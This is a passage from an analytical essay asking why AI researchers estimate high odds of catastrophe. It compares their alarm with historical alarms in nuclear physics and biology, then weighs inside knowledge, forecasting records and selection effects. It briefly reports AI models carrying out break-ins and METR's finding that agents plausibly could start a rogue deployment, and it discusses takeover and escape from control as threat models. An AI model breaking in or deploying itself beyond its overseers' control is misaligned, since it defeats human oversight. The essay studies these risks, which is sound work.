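Other physicists on the bomb project feared what would happen if the bomb worked. On 1 June 1945, a government committee concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Within ten days, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory responded with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which advised against a surprise attack because it would make an arms race likely and international control harder to achieve. The scientists warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017), but did not give a probability. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

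Leo Szilard, one of the committee's seven members, then drafted a petition to the President. The early version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, warned of "devastation on an unimaginable scale", and 59 people signed it. Szilard rewrote it to win more support, and he and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated the day after the Trinity test. He had told Teller in a letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), that the appeal rested on "purely moral considerations". According to *Szilard Petition*, neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

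No calculation could have ended the alarm about nuclear war, because the danger depended on what governments would do. Bethe was sure that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but he wrote in the same article that there was an "immeasurably greater danger" that nations would fail to settle their differences before a nuclear war. Fears about AI also differ in whether the danger comes from the technology or from the people using it. One researcher may fear that people will use AI to kill on a vast scale, and another that AI will escape human control. Both can give the same answer to a question about extinction, but a proof that AI will always obey its operators would reassure only the second.

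### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses, objected in 1971 that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment.

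In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including several who had invented the new methods, published a letter in *Science*. They asked biologists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They gave no probability of harm and said their concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any data existed.

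About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use strains of bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed the restrictions, as did Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate. Erwin Chargaff and Robert Sinsheimer thought the eventual rules were too weak. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the research it funded.

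Biologists could test some of the feared steps separately. In 1975 British researchers reported that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, survived only a few days in the guts of people who swallowed it. The most direct test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. Mark Israel and colleagues (1979) inserted its complete DNA into a weakened strain of K-12 and gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. None of the mice became infected. The experiment covered only one virus and one weakened bacterial strain, so it could not show that other combinations were harmless. But the researchers had chosen a virus that should have revealed a large danger if there was one.

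NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. Evidence was one reason, but biologists' eagerness to use the technique and the new industry growing around it probably contributed too. Still, the alarm faded after people had run experiments that could have shown it was justified. A pause helped because the harm, if it existed, would have come from identifiable experiments that a fairly small community could postpone.

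### Influenza research and mirror bacteria

Later biologists did put numbers on a danger, but their estimates differed enormously. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start a pandemic.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby (2014) used laboratory records to estimate the risk of a pandemic. They put the chance that a worker at a high-containment laboratory would become infected there at about 0.2% per year, and the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does this work. After allowing for how deadly the virus might be, they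 calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier (2015) replied that the records came from ordinary laboratories, whereas his had respirators, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine plans. He reduced the risk for each precaution and concluded that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of more than three million. Multiplying the reductions together ignores any weakness the precautions share, as when two reactor pumps depend on the same power cable.

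Ord's formula shows that even a small doubt about Fouchier's argument greatly raises the estimated risk. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that the risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million per year, some 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. That may still be acceptable, but his calculation could not establish a lower risk.

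In this case, the person who built the viruses was calm, and specialists in neighbouring fields were alarmed. That fits Sjöberg's claim that people responsible for a risk judge it to be smaller. The dispute has continued without a decisive test. The US government paused funding for such experiments in 2014, resumed it under a review system in 2017, and ordered a new pause in 2025.

The warning about mirror bacteria resembles the one about recombinant DNA more closely. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The mirror bacteria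 could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

The group thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and gave no probability of catastrophe. It argued that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Researchers can test parts of the argument, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules, but they can't safely release a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads, because that could cause the disaster the group fears.

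### How unusual is AI?

| Feared danger | Who raised the alarm | Stage of the technology | Probability given | What happened to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Bomb designers | Before the first bomb | None reliable | Calculation, then tests and measurements, ended it |
| Nuclear arms race and war | Bomb project scientists | Weeks before first use | None | It continued as the arms race began |
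| Recombinant DNA | Inventors and users of the method | First experiments | None | It faded after experiments and years of use |
| Influenza research | Mostly scientists in neighbouring fields | After the viruses existed | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year | The dispute continues |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists including would-be builders | At least a decade before they were possible | None | The warning stands |

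Scientists have been alarmed by their own fields before, even about harms to the whole world. How long the alarm lasts seems to depend on what evidence could count against it. Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because existing theory covered the energies in a fireball, and biologists could safely test recombinant DNA on mice instead of people. AI researchers have no accepted theory that rules out an AI takeover, and no safe way to test an AI capable of one. Mirror bacteria can't be tested safely either, but scientists can decide never to build one, whereas companies are already building increasingly capable AI.

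AI insiders' risk estimates are hard to compare with the fears of earlier scientists, which were often not expressed as probabilities. Nobody polled molecular biologists in 1974, so their median estimate for a disastrous epidemic could have been 5% or one in a million. The Franck committee forecast an arms race without assigning odds to it. AI insiders may look extraordinary partly because asking scientists for such numbers is a newer habit. Biologists have sometimes supplied them. Lipsitch and Inglesby's yearly figures for the disputed influenza research imply a 1% to 10% chance of a pandemic if ten laboratories did the work for ten years. This is close to the range many AI researchers give, although their estimates are for a much worse event.

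Without polls, it is also unclear how widely scientists shared earlier fears. Eleven people signed the Berg letter and 70 signed Szilard's petition, but how many of their colleagues agreed is unknown. The AI Impacts survey shows that at least a large minority in AI are very worried. AI may be the first field in which so many insiders were this worried, or earlier fields may have had just as many whom researchers never surveyed.

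These cases are also a biased sample. People remember them because famous scientists sounded an alarm, so they do not show how often scientists fear their own work. The many fields in which specialists were calm left no comparable stories, and scientists must have had other fears that they dropped after a quick calculation and never wrote down. The cases also do not show how often such alarms are justified, because if a warning about human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Arguing that the world will survive AI because it survived atomic tests and recombinant DNA therefore repeats the mistake that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument. A fair count would have to start with a list of new technologies and record what their makers believed before anyone knew the outcomes.

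## Do insiders know something others do not?

AI insiders may be more alarmed than other people because they are better informed. This explanation has three premises: insiders see what AI can do before outsiders do, what they see bears on the chance of a catastrophe, and they interpret it correctly.

Inside knowledge cannot explain why published AI researchers in general are alarmed. In the AI Impacts survey, university researchers, who can rarely use the laboratories' unreleased models, gave the same median of 5% as researchers in industry. The median was also 5% in 2016, long before today's models existed. Inside knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the alarm among staff at frontier laboratories.

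### What laboratory staff see first

Laboratories test models before releasing them, and their staff can read records of misbehaviour that outsiders never see. Anthropic, for instance, found the four break-ins by its models by searching its own transcripts.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of how far ahead the staff are. It assesses how much AI is speeding up AI research and development. If AI can do this work, each model could help build a better successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

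*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by a small METR team, which interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

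The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

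Anthropic's staff seem to have known about the acceleration first. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could have attributed the improvement to a single jump, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

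But outsiders could have learned much of this earlier. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. The private document therefore added a useful qualification, but its estimate was not drastically different. Anthropic also disclosed in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

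Outside organisations publish evidence too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. However, publishing the redacted evidence might not settle that question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

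If insiders were more worried only because they saw evidence earlier, outsiders would become as worried once that evidence came out. The gap would last only if insiders kept getting new evidence first, which may well happen. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release.

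Even so, if insiders see evidence a few months before outsiders do, outsiders' estimates today should resemble those insiders gave a few months ago. If outsiders' estimates are still much lower, the two groups must be interpreting the same evidence differently.

### From capability to catastrophe

Knowing that a system is capable is different from knowing that it will cause a disaster. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

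The LEAP forecasts give a rough idea of how far inside knowledge of AI capabilities could shift someone's risk estimate. An expert who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 6%. If the expert then saw a secret model and became convinced that progress will be rapid, the estimate would rise to 10%. But most of that 10% comes from beliefs about whether people will be able to control such AI, and a benchmark score is weak evidence about that.

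Staff do have some private evidence relevant to whether AI can be controlled. After studying the four companies' internal models, METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But METR has published that conclusion, so anyone can now take it into account.

The people who worry may be those who have studied the public arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

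| Idea | Meaning | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
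| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Most of the experts therefore knew little about the theory behind the worry. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At the same time, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. They may think the danger is real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

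Experts who knew more about AI safety concepts were somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so that knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

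A few safety researchers could account for most of this correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of spread) below everyone else's. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence. Even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated within each group, combining the groups would produce a correlation of about −0.17, because 0.09 × 0.91 × 1.4 × 1.5 ≈ 0.17.

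Familiarity could also be a result of concern. People who fear AI have a reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in AI safety, which probably attracts people who are already worried. Colleagues may also influence opinions, because someone who learns these terms is likely to learn them from worried colleagues. Field tried to change opinions by giving each participant one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do. The survey's response rate was only about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer.

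The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than the others. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 3.6 in industry, 3.3 in universities and 1.6 among safety researchers. The industry group was small and was not drawn specifically from frontier laboratories, so these results are weak evidence about people who work with unreleased models.

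The 25 interviews by Field and colleagues allow a more direct comparison of those people with academics. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs.

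The participants offered several reasons for this division. One who had worked at a frontier company said that insiders had seen for themselves earlier objections to rapid progress prove false. Others mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the laboratories. Each group's workplace may also influence its views. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, whereas an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also said that colleagues at their own institutions tended to share their views.

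The four former employees have had the inside experience but no longer work in the companies' culture. If experience alone produced the belief in a clear path, they should think like current employees, but their views were mixed. Four people are too few to settle anything, and some may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues. A better study would question researchers before they join a laboratory and again soon after they first use its unreleased models. A sudden change in their views at that point would be good evidence for privileged insight, since selection happens earlier and colleagues' influence probably takes longer.

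### Records of forecasting AI progress

Insiders could see the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One way to check their judgment is to compare old forecasts of AI progress with what happened. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about the future of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the two groups had been about equally accurate on those.

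The specialists forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress, superforecasters especially. Across three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The specialists were also far more worried about extinction from AI, but their better record on progress does not establish that they were right about that as well.

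Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of these people gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, if it could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The table compares their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
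|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, particularly for mathematics, where the forecasters correctly expected a twentyfold improvement. The forecasters were less accurate about effects in the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which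 it did.

Accuracy about benchmarks is only weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. A benchmark forecaster can extend a trend and find out within a year whether they were right. Someone forecasting extinction has to judge whether AI will seek power, whether people will notice and whether they can stop it, and a mathematics test gives no feedback on any of these judgments. Two people could make identical forecasts for every benchmark in the table but give extinction probabilities of 0.1% and 20%, and the results would give no reason to trust one more than the other. In the Epoch AI review, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so a year of results could not settle even their disagreement about timing.

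Some people may give extinction a low probability mainly because they expect AI to remain weak. If they keep underestimating its progress, they should raise their estimate. People whose estimate is low because they think capable AI will be easy to control can accept all these results without changing it.

Insiders can also misread the evidence closest to them. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning programmers and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result clearly differed from zero. METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because the experiment probably missed the programmers and tasks that gain most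 from AI.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) similarly said that a survey about how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR's own team has erred in the opposite direction, as it did not expect the acceleration it found at Anthropic.

### Will AI that improves itself keep accelerating?

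Many insiders fear that AI will improve itself so quickly that people lose control of it. The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in the mid-2010s that this is unlikely, because each improvement may be much harder than the last. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as that team, or 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Naam also observed that the chipmaker Intel already uses its computers and thousands of engineers to design better chips, without causing runaway growth.

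The disagreement depends on whether AI speeds up research by more than further progress gets harder, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability multiplies the research done per month by 2ᵃ and the research needed for the next doubling by 2ᵇ. Each doubling then takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the one before. In Naam's example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress continues but slows. If *b* is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes only 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first took a year, any number of further doublings would fit into the next two and a half years, until progress hit a limit that the model leaves out.

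Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic study or see the redacted material, in effect replies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra starts from the premise that AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour.

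Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times to allow for other assumptions, then raises the estimate to about ten because people find the easiest ideas first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, though such self-reports have been unreliable. Progress at Anthropic sped up even though improvements get harder to find, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from speeding up further over the next year.

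This is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot substantially speed up AI research. It is less conclusive against Naam, whose argument is about many rounds of improvement. A company that adopts a very useful tool may work twice as fast from then on without speeding up any further. To show that the acceleration feeds on itself, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising after allowing for growth in staff and computing power. Anthropic has redacted the details about bottlenecks that would help outsiders judge this. Cotra calls the extrapolation to superintelligence within a year naive, and METR stresses how uncertain its own interpretation is.

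### The certainty trough

People who make a technology may doubt it more than its users do simply because they know how it was made. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. Guidance engineers knew how many assumptions lay behind the official accuracy figures. Managers and officers who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures tended to trust them. Outsiders who opposed the missiles or preferred bombers were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident middle group forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

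AI fits this pattern only partly. Researchers who train models know they cannot fully explain or predict what the models do, and customers who see a polished product may not realise this. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most likely to think people overstate the risks, which would fit the pattern if many of them use AI rather than develop it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, as Brinsa notes, while MacKenzie's managers were confident. Laboratory researchers in the interviews were also more confident than academics that AI will learn to do AI research. They seem surer than outsiders that the technology will work, though many doubt it will be safe.

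The trough does not always hold either. General Electric built reactors and still gave odds of 400 trillion to one against a failure that independent experts thought far more likely. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers in the 1990s, found that some were less alert to their models' flaws than scientists who worked mainly with observations. The modellers had invested years in building and using the models.

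Even where the pattern holds, it predicts doubt, not how high people will think the risk is. An engineer who distrusts an official risk of one in a million might think the true figure is one in a thousand, which is still far below 5%. To test the idea on AI, researchers would need to ask developers, managers, committed users and critics for a range of probabilities for the same catastrophe, then compare how wide the ranges are as well as how high.

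## Selection of worried people into the field

AI researchers could be more alarmed than outsiders even if their work had taught them nothing about the danger, because people already worried about AI may be more likely to enter the field or stay in it.

Selection would affect a survey's results even if every researcher answered, unlike nonresponse bias. It also differs from researchers becoming worried after they join, because those researchers have at least encountered something new on the job, such as evidence or persuasive colleagues. One survey cannot distinguish selection from a later change of mind, because someone who now gives extinction a 20% chance may have given it either 20% or 1% as a student.

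Worried people can become overrepresented at several points in a career. A student who fears AI may enter safety research instead of finance. Organisations and donors that aim to prevent a catastrophe will tend to hire and fund people who think one is possible. Departures can raise or lower the share of worried people, because a safety researcher who stops believing in the danger has less reason to stay, while an engineer at a frontier laboratory may leave because they have started believing in it.

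### How strong the effect could be

A simple model shows that fairly mild selection can greatly raise a group's median estimate. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or log-odds of about −4.6. Each extra unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose people qualified to work on AI have a median estimate of 1% for the chance of catastrophe, and the log-odds of their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. About two-thirds of them then give estimates between 0.14% and 7%. Suppose also that each extra unit of log-odds multiplies a person's chance of joining the field by 1.65. Someone who says 10% is then 3.3 times as likely to join as someone who says 1%.

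The number of people who join with log-odds *x* depends on how many qualified people hold that view and on how likely they are to join. If *k* is the natural logarithm of 1.65, or 0.5, the number is proportional to

exp(−(*x* − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(*kx*)

Completing the square turns this into another bell curve with the same standard deviation but a higher mean:

μ + *k*σ²

With these numbers, the new mean is −4.6 + 0.5 × 4 = −2.6, which corresponds to a probability of 7%. The median among those who join is therefore seven times the median among qualified people, even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

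Selection could build up through small effects at several stages. If entry, hiring, funding and staying in the job each favoured worried people by a factor of 1.13 per unit of worry, the combined factor would be about 1.65.

The result depends heavily on how much qualified people disagree to begin with, because the formula squares the standard deviation. The table keeps the median at 1% and the joining factor at 1.65.

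| Standard deviation of log-odds | Range of the middle two-thirds | Median among those who join |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% to 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.14% to 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.05% to 17% | 48% |

Selection can have little effect on a field's views about risk when a long operating record keeps opinions close together. An airline could not hire only pilots who think one flight in ten crashes, for example, because hardly anyone thinks so. Advanced AI has no such record, so people disagree much more about its risks and selection can have a larger effect.

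A standard deviation of 2 in log-odds is plausible for AI. If the middle half of the answers in the AI Impacts survey ran from about 1% to 20%, their standard deviation was about 2.4. But some of that spread probably comes from people who made up a number on the spot, and those numbers cannot have influenced their choice of career. Settled beliefs may vary much less, which would make selection correspondingly weaker.

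### Groups that gathered because of the risk

People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe give much higher estimates of its probability than AI researchers in general. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a median estimate of 20% for the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for the chance that this will happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted.

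These outcomes include more than extinction. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present might count if it could have been drastically better still. The specialists disagreed widely, with one giving about 2% in both answers and another more than 95%. Bensinger had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the first question, but only 11 of the 19 who answered did.

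Nine months earlier, other researchers had surveyed many of the same organisations for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They invited 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, even though the question also covered people's misuse of AI. MIRI staff made up about a fifth of the 2021 respondents who named an employer, but only 2% in 2020. The 2020 respondents also chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

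In February 2026, 59 people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their mean was 34%, and nine of them said 70% or more.

The model can reproduce figures like these even if safety specialists have no special knowledge. If they came from a population of AI researchers with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 2, the same joining factor of 1.65 would give them a median of 28%. However, the model also predicts that specialists disagree with one another as much as other researchers do. The middle half of the summit answers ran from 14% to 50%, which implies a standard deviation of only about 1.3. The organisers may have seldom invited people with very low estimates, or discussion among colleagues may have brought their opinions closer together.

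An audience can select itself in the same way. In March 2026 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then joined a moderated conversation and answered questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the event. They adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or similar disempowerment, but told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and offered seven answer ranges.

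Before the talk, the attendees' median answer was already in the 40–60% range. Those who had heard little about the subject started out about as worried as those who knew it well, so studying the arguments at length cannot be why the group was so worried. Of all attendees, 93% agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. If the attendees came from a population with the voters' views, people who agreed were nearly six times as likely to end up in the sample as people who did not.

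After the event, the median was in the 60–80% range, and the mean had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. An hour of argument raised the average by about six points, whereas the audience had arrived about 45 points above the AI researchers' median. Selection does not account for all of that earlier gap, because the assumption of unimpeded companies and the wide answer ranges probably raised the figures, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Some people may also have raised their estimates after the event because they felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

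### Specialists and generalists in the 2022 tournament

If people tend to study whatever worries them, specialists in nuclear war and pandemics should also give higher estimates of those risks than generalists do. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows that comparison. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters first forecast alone, then discussed most of their forecasts in teams and could revise them. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

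The table combines the median forecasts for 2100 that Hadshar reports for AI, Williams for pathogens, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* for nuclear weapons. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists in that risk | Superforecasters | Ratio |
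|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |

The specialists gave the higher figure every time, as selection predicts, but the groups were small: about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and seven for pathogens. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a larger study, found the same pattern for nuclear war. In it, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*.

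But in the tournament, people's own specialities seem to have mattered less than this suggests. Experts from other fields put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, the same as the nuclear specialists did, and experts on existential risk in general put it at 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for other dangers. The expert group may have contained many people who expect disasters of all kinds.

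The way the organisers found their experts makes this plausible. Williams explains that they recruited partly through organisations working on existential risk, and warns that the biology specialists were unlikely to be representative of their field. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on existential risk. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

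Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on questions that usually resolve within two years, where predicting little change is often right, and they may carry that habit over to questions about extinction. How worried the specialists seem therefore depends on the group they are compared with. College graduates, whom the organisers surveyed separately, gave extinction from nuclear weapons a 2% chance by 2100. The nuclear specialists were more worried than the superforecasters but calmer than the graduates, and experts are usually calmer than the public.

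The tournament is also a rough test of whether inside knowledge or selection better explains the specialists' alarm. If the specialists were worried because they knew more, they could have shared what they knew, and the gap should have shrunk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. That result is easier to explain if the two groups arrived with different priors and had no data that could correct either. Their disagreement also went beyond whether powerful AI will exist. When Hadshar and the tournament's organisers later asked participants to assume AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and the median AI specialist gave it 6%.

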